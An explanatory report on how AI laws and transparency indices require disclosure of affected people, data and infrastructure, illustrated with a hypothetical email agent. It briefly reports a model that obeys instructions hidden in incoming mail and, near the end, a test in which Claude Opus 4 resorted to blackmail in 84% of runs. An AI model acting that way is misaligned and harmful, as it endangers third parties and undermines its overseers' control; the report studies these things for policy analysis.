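# Advance disclosure of the people, data and infrastructure that powerful AI systems will affect

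## What is an advance disclosure of affected people, data and infrastructure?

An advance disclosure is a statement an organisation makes before it puts an AI system to real use, describing who and what it expects the system to affect. It can cover the system's users, people who never use it, the data it will process, and the computers, networks and power supplies it will draw on or act upon. Road builders and chemical manufacturers have filed comparable statements for decades. The practice is newer in AI, and people still disagree about how specific the statement should be. A company can write that its system may affect the public, which is true of almost any system, or it can specify how many people, which places and what kinds of record it expects to affect.

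In a hypothetical example, a mail company offers its 500,000 customers an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a mailbox). The agent reads each customer's incoming mail, drafts replies and sends them. It runs on a model from a separate AI developer. The agent also handles messages from people with accounts elsewhere, including many doctors, landlords, colleagues and relatives who never signed up for it.

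Real products already do something close to this. Hawkins (2026) describes in *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* how Anthropic's assistant Claude can answer a user's mail. Hively (2026) reports in *Gemini Could Be Poking Through Your Emails* that Google's Gemini summarises messages and drafts replies inside Gmail, with many of the features on by default.

### What the statement covers and who makes it

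An affected party is any person, group or organisation whose interests the system may change, for better or worse. Third parties are the affected parties who do not build, deploy or use it. For the email agent, these are the outside correspondents and the people whom the messages merely mention, such as the patient in a doctor's letter. A disclosure about data describes the records the system will take in (message text, attachments, addresses). Most of those records are about somebody, so disclosures about data and about people overlap.

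The agent affects two kinds of infrastructure. It uses data centres and the electricity that powers them, and it acts on other companies' mail servers, which receive whatever it sends. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed that companies share the location and ownership of their large computing clusters, the main energy source and the total computing power before they begin training a major new model. These items all concern what the model consumes, so they would be informative to a power company but not to the operator of a mail server that the finished agent will write to.

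The statement can come from the developer, which builds the model or system, or from the deployer, which uses it in its own work or services. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, calls the first a "provider". In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. One company can hold both roles, and the boundary between them is not always clear. The mail company deploys the agent in its service, but because it has also integrated a model into its own product, EU law would probably class it as a "downstream provider" too.

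### Timing and audience

"Before deployment" can mean several dates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment, in which a developer uses a system itself, from external deployment to private customers or the public. External deployment may start with a small group and widen later. A disclosure can precede internal use, limited release or general release, and the date chosen affects who remains uninformed until then.

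The earliest date matters because a system may be in use before its public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. They recommend that developers write a system card, a document on a system's capabilities, tests and safeguards, before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and government agencies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI developers, whose legal obligations begin mainly at external release, with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

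There may also be little time to prepare the disclosure. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite the 24 hours that Anthropic set aside to stress-test its model Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. In a day, a developer could publish a statement prepared earlier but would have very little time to find out whom it should cover. Internal use also affects people outside the company. If the developer of the email agent first tries it on its employees' mailboxes, the agent will handle mail from everyone who writes to those employees, before any customer has seen the product.

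The statement can go to the affected person, to the public, or to a reviewer, such as a regulator or outside evaluator, who examines the plan and can object to it. Charnock and colleagues would give the public a high-level summary and reserve sensitive detail for regulators and trusted evaluators, because a full account of safeguards and workflows could help attackers or competitors. Belfield would likewise keep cluster locations from the public, though he doubts they will stay secret, since anyone with satellite images can often spot gas turbines or a new power connection. The questions Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer cover the model's tasks, how long it runs unsteered, and who inside the company has access, but not which outsiders its work may affect.

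Existing transparency practices suit some audiences better than others. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. Among the builders, 53% thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. Participants were recruited through an online panel and personal contacts, so the percentages may not represent these groups exactly. The survey had no group for people who never use the systems.

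### Disclosure, assessment and consent

An impact assessment is the analysis behind a disclosure. The standards body ISO (2025) describes it as work to understand how an AI system and its foreseeable applications may affect individuals, groups or society. The final draft of its standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has one clause on performing the assessment and another on recording and reporting it, with separate headings for "directly affected" and "other relevant" interested parties. An outside correspondent whose message the agent answers seems to belong under "directly affected", although she is not a user.

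EU law has the same two steps. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and then notify a public authority of the results. Detail can be lost between the steps. An organisation may study its system for months and publish one sentence, or guess for an afternoon and publish forty pages, so someone who has only the disclosure will struggle to tell how thorough the assessment was.

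Consent is permission from an affected person. It may be based on a disclosure, but a disclosure alone is not consent. A court had to distinguish the two in a case about a system similar to the email agent. Google scanned Gmail messages by machine to build user profiles and target advertising, and argued in a California lawsuit that both its users and the people who wrote to them had consented. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh declined to dismiss the case. According to Glist and McMeley's *What's in Your Privacy Policy?* (2013), she found that the terms of service showed only that Google had the capacity to intercept messages, "not that it will", and that they disclosed the advertising but not the profiles. She also rejected the argument that people without Gmail accounts had consented by exchanging email with Gmail users.

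The ruling let the case continue and did not decide whether Google was liable. Four years later Koh refused to approve a settlement in a related case about users of other mail services. According to *Judge Rejects Google Deal Over Email Scanning* (Roberts, 2017), the proposed notice did not clearly disclose that Google scanned those people's messages to profile the Gmail users they wrote to. Both rulings concern American wiretap and privacy law, and scanning mail for advertisements is narrower than answering it. But the 2013 notice was vague about what the company would do, and outsiders had never agreed to it. Any advance disclosure could have the same faults.

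### Four levels of detail

Level of detail means how closely a disclosure identifies what the system will affect. It runs from general through category and quantified to named. For the email agent, the four levels might look like this:

| Level | People | Data | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: a broad reference | Members of the public who use email | Personal information | Cloud services |
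| Category: the kinds of people, records and facilities | Account holders, and the people who write to them, including patients, job applicants and children | Message text, attachments and contact lists, including health and financial details | Rented data centres; other companies' mail servers |
| Quantified: numbers and places for each category | 500,000 account holders, by country, with an estimate of how many outsiders write to them | Messages processed per day, and how long the company keeps them | Number of data centres, their regions and their yearly electricity use |
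| Named: identified individuals, organisations or sites | A particular sender, or a particular clinic | A particular message and its attachments | A particular data centre and its operator |

A single disclosure can mix levels. The mail company might name its data centres, count its customers and describe outside correspondents only by category. A public list of everyone who writes to the company's customers would be a serious breach of privacy. Naming people works better when the notice goes privately to the person concerned, for example as a line in the agent's reply explaining that software read her message and wrote the answer.

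The quantified level here keeps the categories and attaches figures to them, because a total alone doesn't show whether the agent will handle hospital correspondence or mostly shop receipts. Adding figures lets people check the company's forecast afterwards. If its estimate of how many outsiders write to the customers turns out to be off by half, somebody can ask why. A statement that the agent may affect members of the public can't be checked this way, because it will be true whatever happens.

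### Why general-purpose models make the question hard

If a system has one job, its intended use (the use its developer states it is for) largely determines who it will affect. Software that sorts chest X-rays, for example, affects patients who have chest X-rays in the hospitals that buy it. It is harder to identify who a general-purpose model will affect, because it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into many products, so its developer does not choose most of the uses. Bengio and colleagues report that deployment across so many sectors makes it difficult for developers and regulators to track all the applications of one model, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure across them. The same problem applies to agents, since the European Commission notes that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model. *Regulating AI Agents*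 (2026) traces many of the effects on particular people and groups to deployment, when somebody puts the agent to a specific use.

The two organisations therefore know different things. The developer knows what data went into training, how the model did on internal tests and what safety problems came up, and often publishes little of this. The deployer knows its customers, the countries they live in and which actions the agent may take without asking, but may know little about the model. Suppose the developer's tests found that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an incoming message. The people affected would then include everyone in a customer's address book, not just those who write to the customer. The mail company could disclose this only if the developer had told it about the finding.

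Information about an AI system reaches the people it affects in several steps. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces these steps for hiring software under the EU AI Act. The model's developer publishes a summary and gives technical information to the company that builds the application. That company supplies the software to a human resources department with instructions for use. The department then tells job applicants what part the system played in the decision. Each recipient depends on what the sender chose or was required to include.

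*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a related weakness. A company that builds on someone else's model cannot probe it as it would its own, so its explanations of the product's outputs rest on its suppliers' explanations, which become less reliable as they pass down the chain. The paper is about explaining individual predictions, but a deployer's forecast of affected people depends on suppliers in the same way if it is assembled from their documents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that users at the end of the chain may not know that such a model powers the application they are using. The outside correspondent is even further removed, since she has not seen the application.

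Neither company has much commercial reason to close the gap for her. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in preventing harms from AI, because many of the potential harms fall on third parties. The same reasoning presumably applies to the cost of identifying those third parties.

### Consent and review

People want advance disclosure for two main purposes. One is consent, where an affected person decides whether to accept what the system will do to her or her data. The other is review, where someone outside the organisation deploying the system decides whether it should go ahead, and on what conditions. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow a test from financial reporting that fits both purposes, under which information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably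 be expected to influence the reader's decision. The EU Act's definition of informed consent, which covers people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems, similarly requires the person to know every aspect of the test relevant to her decision to participate. *Update Opacity* (2026), on how to tell people about changes to AI systems, also favours disclosing what is relevant rather than as much as possible, with the level of detail depending on the reader's role.

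If that is the right test, the right level of detail depends on who will use the disclosure. A customer of the mail company who is deciding whether to switch on the agent needs to know that it will read her medical mail and may answer without asking her first. Whether it does the same for 5,000 or 500,000 other people hardly affects her choice. For a reviewer, the total matters a great deal, as do the countries, the share of sensitive correspondence and the dependence on any one data centre. The names of individual senders would add little and would create a privacy problem. A reviewer may still want some names, such as that of a clinic whose patients' letters pass through the agent, in order to contact it with questions.

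The outside correspondent does not fit either arrangement well. Her message may reach the agent before anyone has told her the agent exists, and a more detailed notice on the mail company's website would not change that. Unless the company finds a way to reach her first, a reviewer may be the only person who can weigh her interests before deployment.

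## How much detail do AI laws require before deployment?

Many AI laws require no statement about the people a system will affect, and those that do mostly require only categories of people. The rules for deployers, above all Article 27 of the EU AI Act, require certain organisations to record which groups a system is likely to affect. The rules for developers of the most capable models cover a model's purpose and whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. The requirements for training data and computing power are more exact, and a few laws require figures and even the names of websites. None of the AI laws described below would require the mail company to state, before launch, how many outside correspondents its agent will write to.

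### The six items of Article 27

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before a deployer first uses a high-risk system. The text that the European Commission publishes lists six items. A bank that plans to score loan applicants with software from an outside supplier might answer them like this:

1. The process in which it will use the system: a loan officer sees the score before deciding.
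2. The period and frequency of use: two years, for every application.
3. The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that context: applicants, and perhaps guarantors.
4. The specific risks of harm to those categories: people who have recently moved to the country may score badly because their credit history is short.
5. The human oversight: when an officer may overrule the score.
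6. The response if the harm occurs: who inside the bank takes charge, and how an applicant can complain.

The third item determines how specifically the bank must describe the people affected. Because the categories must fit "the specific context", an answer such as "consumers" would probably be too broad, but the Article does not require the bank to count people. The second item comes closer to requiring a number, but it concerns how often the system is used. The answer "every application" would seem to satisfy it whether the bank receives 200 applications a year or 200,000.

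The wording also covers people whom the system doesn't score. A guarantor, or a child in the applicant's household, could count as likely to be affected. Article 27 gives no test for how remote an effect must be before the deployer can leave it out, so two banks with the same software could include different groups of people.

For the fourth item, the bank must take into account the information the system's provider supplied. It may also rely, "in similar cases", on an earlier assessment or one the provider carried out. This saves work, but a provider that writes one assessment for all its customers has an incentive to choose categories broad enough to suit them all.

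Non-binding guidance goes further than the law in considering how many people a system will affect. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers applying for EU funding. The method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, as *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains. The rating depends on the probability and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the effort needed to put it right. A bank that followed this method would need at least a rough estimate of how many applicants to expect, though the guidance is intended for scientists and ethics reviewers.

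### Who must file, and with whom

The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private companies fall outside it even when their system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so a city council that hires with it must carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer need not.

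Article 27 also exempts systems intended for critical infrastructure. According to the Commission's overview, these systems count as high-risk because the failure of a safety component in a transport network can put lives at risk. Their developers still have to manage risks and write instructions, but the network's operator does not have to file a FRIA identifying which groups of people depend on the network. This is probably the largest gap in the Article for disclosure about infrastructure.

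The deployer must send its results on a standard template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that oversees AI systems under the Act, but does not have to wait for approval. Affected people do not receive the assessment. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is public, whereas a bank need not share its assessment with anyone except the market surveillance authority.

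### When the duty starts

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start date for Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July. Many guides still give the old date. The change is easy to miss because the new start-date clause does not mention Article 27. The clause postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 27 is in the third.

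Some older systems are exempt from the high-risk rules, and others get more time to comply. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Developers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives 31 December 2030 for these systems, but the regulation is the binding text.

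The template is still a draft, which the European Commission announced on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and has invited deployers to try it on their own systems. The questions follow the six items. Deployers will have to use the final version once the Commission adopts it, so the wording of a single question could decide whether they estimate how many people are affected or only list the groups. Under the amended Article, they may also copy or refer to the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

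### Government agencies in the United States and Canada

The nearest American equivalent applies to the federal government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when an agency uses its output as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, the agency must assess in writing its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

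An agency can describe the people affected only as "the public", though a careful agency would name specific groups. The assessment can stay inside the agency, where someone who did not build the system reviews it. Outsiders see a yearly inventory of uses and a summary of any waiver from the safeguards. A person whose benefits depend on the system might learn that it exists without learning how the agency expected it to affect people like her.

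Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before an automated system begins to make or support administrative decisions, and to post the results online. The assessment has roughly 100 questions, most with fixed answers that carry points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

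The level determines what the department must do. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, and a Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. A second group of questions covers safeguards such as consultation and data quality, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points may reduce its risk score by 15%. A score of 55% would then fall to 46.75%, which moves the system from Level III to Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision.

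A separate question scores reversibility, with one point for "reversible", two for "likely reversible", three for "difficult to reverse" and four for "irreversible". A similar scale covers how long the effects last. The score accounts for reach mainly by the kind of people and interests affected. The department says whether its clients are particularly vulnerable, and rates the effects on rights, health, economic interests and the sustainability of ecosystems. A benefits system for 3,000 people could therefore score much the same as one for three million.

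The points make assessments easy to compare, but they can hide the most important answer. Moving from "reversible" to "irreversible" adds three points to a scale that runs to well over 100, so this answer alone would rarely change the level. Mantelero's method avoids this problem because, as Rijo notes, it doesn't average across rights, so a very high danger to one right stays visible beside several low ones. But the Canadian approach makes it hard for a department to write a worrying assessment and then do nothing about it, because points lead to duties automatically, whereas Article 27 lets the deployer choose its own measures.

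### Intended uses and catastrophic risk

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets different duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must document the tasks a model is meant to perform, the kinds of system that other companies can build it into, and their acceptable use policy. They must also record the computing power used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. Few other AI rules require figures about infrastructure. The authorities can request this file, and companies that build on the model receive a shorter version without the computing and energy figures. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties also apply to developers outside the EU, according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

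Article 53 does not require developers to list the groups their models could affect. The email agent's developer could describe its model as suitable for "drafting text, answering questions and operating software tools" and list mail assistants among the possible products. The mail company would learn from this description what it may build, but neither it nor the authorities would learn that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, or whom this could harm.

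Developers of the largest models have extra duties concerning "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed to show that they comply. Signatories assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Before release, they send the AI Office a report on the model that includes a high-level account of how they expect people to use it. The code mentions infrastructure more directly in its rules on incidents, which give developers two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

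California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. By the day they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that states the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

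The "intended uses" requirement is loose. A list such as "writing, coding and research" would seem to satisfy it, but those uses could affect almost any group of people. The catastrophic-risk summary is narrower but leaves out most ordinary harm. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack, a serious crime committed by the AI system itself, or the system's escape from human control. The report therefore would not need to anticipate the email agent forwarding 1,000 patients' letters to the wrong addresses.

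SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, and Kodama and Chen note that a developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A developer whose framework included a commitment about affected third parties could therefore be fined for ignoring it, but developers have little reason to volunteer such a commitment.

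New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to the California law, but Kodama and Chen identify two ways in which it is stricter. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must be more detailed. The extra detail concerns how developers manage severe risks, not which people a model will affect.

### Training data

The most exact disclosures concern training data. Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. They must give the amount of data in broad ranges, identify the main public datasets and web crawlers they used, and disclose whether they used their customers' data. They must also list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of material taken from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever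 is fewer.

This reaches the named level, so a newspaper can search the list for its own site and decide whether to pursue a copyright claim. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives this as a purpose of the summaries, and reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published one. The list is much less useful to a person whose comments on somebody else's website ended up in the data. She may find the website but not herself, and she may not find even the website if it falls in the other 90%.

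California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI that developers offer to the public and requires them to disclose twelve items about their training data. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. A developer can answer the question about personal information with just "yes", which would be true of nearly every large model and doesn't show whether the information consists of published biographies or medical records.

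Both laws cover the data used to train the model, but the email agent's correspondents have more reason to worry about what it will read after launch. If neither the developer nor the mail company trains on customers' mail, both could publish a perfect training-data summary without mentioning the messages that pass through the agent every day. Even very specific training-data rules therefore require little disclosure of the data that a system will affect.

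### Internal use and outside auditors

SB 53 is unusual in requiring some reporting on internal deployment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential and exempts them from its public records law.

Kodama and Chen explain that the summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer arranges with the office. They are also not strictly advance disclosures, because a company could start using a model the day after filing one and not report on it for almost three months. The summaries again concern catastrophic risk, so they need not cover outsiders who email employees while the company tests an email agent on staff mailboxes.

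The EU's approach to internal use is less clear but potentially broader. The introduction to the AI Act says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company would therefore have to know whether its internal tests affect anyone's rights before relying on the exemption, and tests that involve reading outsiders' mail might well do so. But this passage guides how courts interpret the Act and does not itself impose a duty, so a company could do that analysis without showing it to anyone.

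In the United States, six companies also made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before there are standards for them to apply. Auditors could make a company's statements more reliable. But both commitments concern how a company controls its work, and neither requires it to describe the people its systems will affect.

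### The rules side by side

The table uses the four levels from general to named. "None" means the rule does not require the item, although a company may include it.

| Rule | Who discloses, and to whom | People and third parties | Data | Infrastructure | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers; to a national authority | Category | None, but may refer to a data protection assessment | None; critical infrastructure systems exempt | 2 December 2027 |
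| EU AI Act, Article 53 file | Developers of general-purpose models; to authorities on request, and partly to companies that build on the model | None; intended tasks only | Category and quantified, for training data | Quantified: computing power and energy | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 summary | The same developers; to the public | None | Quantified in ranges; main datasets and websites named | None | 2 August 2025 |
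| SB 53, transparency report | Developers of the largest models; to the public | None; intended uses and, for large companies, catastrophic risk | None | Only as part of catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, internal use | Large developers; to a state office, in confidence | Only as part of catastrophic risk | None | Only as part of catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers; to the public and the state | Similar to SB 53 | None | Similar to SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
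| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI; to the public | None | Category, with ranges, for training data | None | 1 January 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies; to an internal reviewer, with a public inventory | General or category | Quality of the data | None | April 2026 |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments; to the public | Category, with scores | Category: source and type | None; effects on ecosystems scored | April 2020 |
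| White House Accord | Six companies; to outside auditors | None | None | None | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |

As the "people" column shows, rules for deployers require an account of who is affected, while rules for developers require intended uses, catastrophic risks or training data. This division matches what each side knows, but it works only if the two share information and every important deployment has a deployer with a duty to report. The Article 53 file lists the model's intended tasks, and the deployer must work out for itself whom those tasks will affect. Most private deployers have no duty to report who is affected.

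The email agent falls into this gap because the mail company is private, its service is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the company does not train a model large enough to be covered by SB 53. From December 2027, a bank that builds a credit scorer on the same model will have to describe the affected groups to an authority. The AI Act requires no equivalent filing from the mail company before it offers its agent to 500,000 customers, though European data protection law may still require an assessment of the personal data in their messages.

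## What do AI developers actually disclose?

Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do and what users may not do with them. They publish much less about who uses the models, and almost nothing about the people affected by that use. The broadest evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score large AI companies ("foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose model"). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

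Usage data and impact were among the weakest subjects. Companies earned 25% of the available points on usage data and 29% on impact, compared with 69% on acceptable use policies. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and Meta, earned no points on usage data.

The scores apply to models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all of which now have successors. Some companies probably publish more today, because California has since begun requiring transparency reports and the EU's requirement for training-data summaries was only just starting then. But neither rule is about usage or affected people.

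### How a company earns a point

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the 23 companies contacted (30%) submitted their own reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from information those companies had already made public. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part.

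Each indicator has a definition, a rule for awarding the point and a sample answer. Two researchers score it separately as 0 or 1 and settle any disagreement by discussion. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Every indicator counts the same, so disclosing a list of software updates earns as much as disclosing the energy used in training.

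For 2025 the team tightened several rules because vague answers had been earning points. A developer could previously score by saying that its model was capable of "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for, which raises the requirement roughly from the general level to the category level.

The fall from 58 to 41 may partly reflect stricter rules and the addition of new companies, not just growing secrecy. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and nine are unchanged, and the four companies that joined the index this time all scored below average. But seven of the nine companies assessed in both years scored lower the second time, and some had stopped disclosing information they previously gave. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave an energy figure for training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and then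 stopped naming one.

### Where the model is used, and by whom

The published reports break down the scores. The table compares two of them, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *IBM Transparency Report*, on the indicators most closely related to who and what a system affects. IBM's total of 95 was the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic came fourth with 46.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Anthropic (Claude 4) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
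|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | Monthly queries for each main distribution channel | No point: no information found | Point: says it has no usage data |
| Geographic statistics | Usage by country, even if incomplete or vague | Point: top 30 countries by share of use | No point: says only that most use of its own platform is in the US |
| External products | The five leading products that others have built on the model | No point: customer stories, unranked | Point: says it has no such figures |
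| Users of own products | Monthly users of the developer's five main products | No point: "cannot disclose" | Point: says it has no such figures |
| Enterprise users | The five largest business customers | No point: "cannot disclose" | No point: could have ranked customers by revenue |
| Government use | The five largest government contracts | No point: "cannot disclose" | Point: says it needs customers' consent |
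| Energy and water | Amounts used in the final training run | No points | Both points |

IBM scored 80% on usage data and Anthropic 60%, but Anthropic discloses more about where people use Claude than IBM does about where people use Granite. Three of IBM's four points for usage data rest on a single statement that the company has no access to outside usage data. IBM earned the point for government use without naming a government.

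There is a case for giving developers credit when they disclose that they lack information. Companies told Wan and colleagues that others, such as cloud suppliers, held some of the information, and the researchers decided it was worth knowing who lacked what. A regulator who reads IBM's answer, for example, learns to ask IBM's customers instead. But some information is missing because of contract terms. IBM owns watsonx.ai, the platform through which it sells Granite, and its terms bar the Granite team from seeing how outside customers use it. Those customers presumably like this arrangement, but it leaves IBM unable to estimate how many people its model reaches, and anyone comparing total scores would mistake that gap for openness.

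Even a full answer to the geographic question would show only where the users are. If the mail company's customers were all in Ireland, a country table would list only Ireland, no matter how many of their correspondents lived in Brazil.

The enterprise and government indicators could reveal more, because readers can work out who is affected when they know who a customer is and what it uses the model for. One sample answer gives the invented example of a country that uses the model to summarise legal documents in its lower courts, which would affect the parties in those cases. Anthropic publishes more than 50 customer case studies and has announced government agreements, but it would not say which customers or contracts are the largest.

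Totals are easier to find. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported more than one million business customers. This is a limited quantified disclosure, since the figure alone doesn't break those customers down by category.

### Nearly all of it comes after release

Most of these indicators concern past use. Anthropic earned its geographic point with a usage report from September 2025, about four months after it released Claude 4. A developer has no usage figures for a model it hasn't launched, so it could not meet most of these indicators on release day. It could publish the previous model's figures as a rough forecast, but none of the 100 indicators requires this or any other forecast of who will be affected.

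Some indicators are forward-looking. All 13 companies state which uses they permit and prohibit, nine publish some sort of roadmap for coming models or products, and seven describe the stages of a release. Google says it may start with internal testing, then move to trusted outside testers, then to a small portion of its users, with extra precautions before it admits anyone under 18. This is probably the closest any large developer in the index comes to saying in advance who will encounter a model and in what order, but it covers only users and testers.

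An acceptable use policy is limited evidence of whom an AI system will affect. It lists what customers have promised not to do, but a ban on surveillance, for example, doesn't identify the people affected by permitted uses. An email agent could read a stranger's letter to her doctor without breaking an ordinary policy.

### People who never use the model

The index has become more exact but somewhat narrower. The 2023 and 2024 editions included a question about the market sectors that a model affects. Wan and colleagues replaced most of the old impact indicators with ones about the make-up of applications and users. This makes scoring more reliable, because companies can count monthly users but can easily give a vague answer about affected sectors. However, the impact score now mostly reflects information about customers.

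The criteria for training data do cover non-users who supply material to the model, both people and organisations. To score fully on them, a developer must say how it pays the workers who produce its data, where they live and what protections they have. It must also name its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explain how a website can opt out. There are no comparable criteria for the people the model's output reaches.

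The indicator on notice shows the same limit. Where a company trains on data from its own products, it must explain how users of those products find out. The correspondents whose words are in that data aren't mentioned. Anthropic's deletion rules similarly give control to the account holder, who can delete a conversation and have it removed from the company's storage within 30 days. Someone whose email a user pasted into the conversation has no such button. (Anthropic lost the point for a different reason: it hadn't made clear how a deletion request changes the training data for models now in training or still to come.)

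The most specific account of affected people in Anthropic's report appears under benefits. The company cites Rising Academies, a school network whose maths tutor runs on Claude. The tutor had reached more than 150,000 students, many of them in Ghana, Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda, and the reported gain was equivalent to about a year of learning. The example states who was affected, how many, where and by how much, as an advance disclosure at the quantified level would. But it is a success story that the company selected and reported after the fact.

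One such case was enough to earn the point, because any quantitative assessment of benefits qualifies. IBM earned the same point by reporting two customers' efficiency gains, including a 220% increase in match reports at the US Open tennis tournament. Neither company had to give a matching figure for people who were worse off. A developer that can count the students its model has helped could presumably also count, or at least estimate, the people exposed to one of the model's known faults.

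### What system cards measure

Developers describe harm mainly in system cards. The passages of Claude 4's system card that Stanford CRFM collected sort risks by type, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, and hate and discrimination. Some of these types imply a group of people, as child safety does, but most describe what the model might do without identifying who would be harmed.

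Developers often report precise test results. With its strongest safeguards in place, Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of a set of requests that broke the company's rules. In one test scenario, it resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Estimating how many people such behaviour would affect requires knowing how often the same situations arise in real use, and companies rarely publish that usage data.

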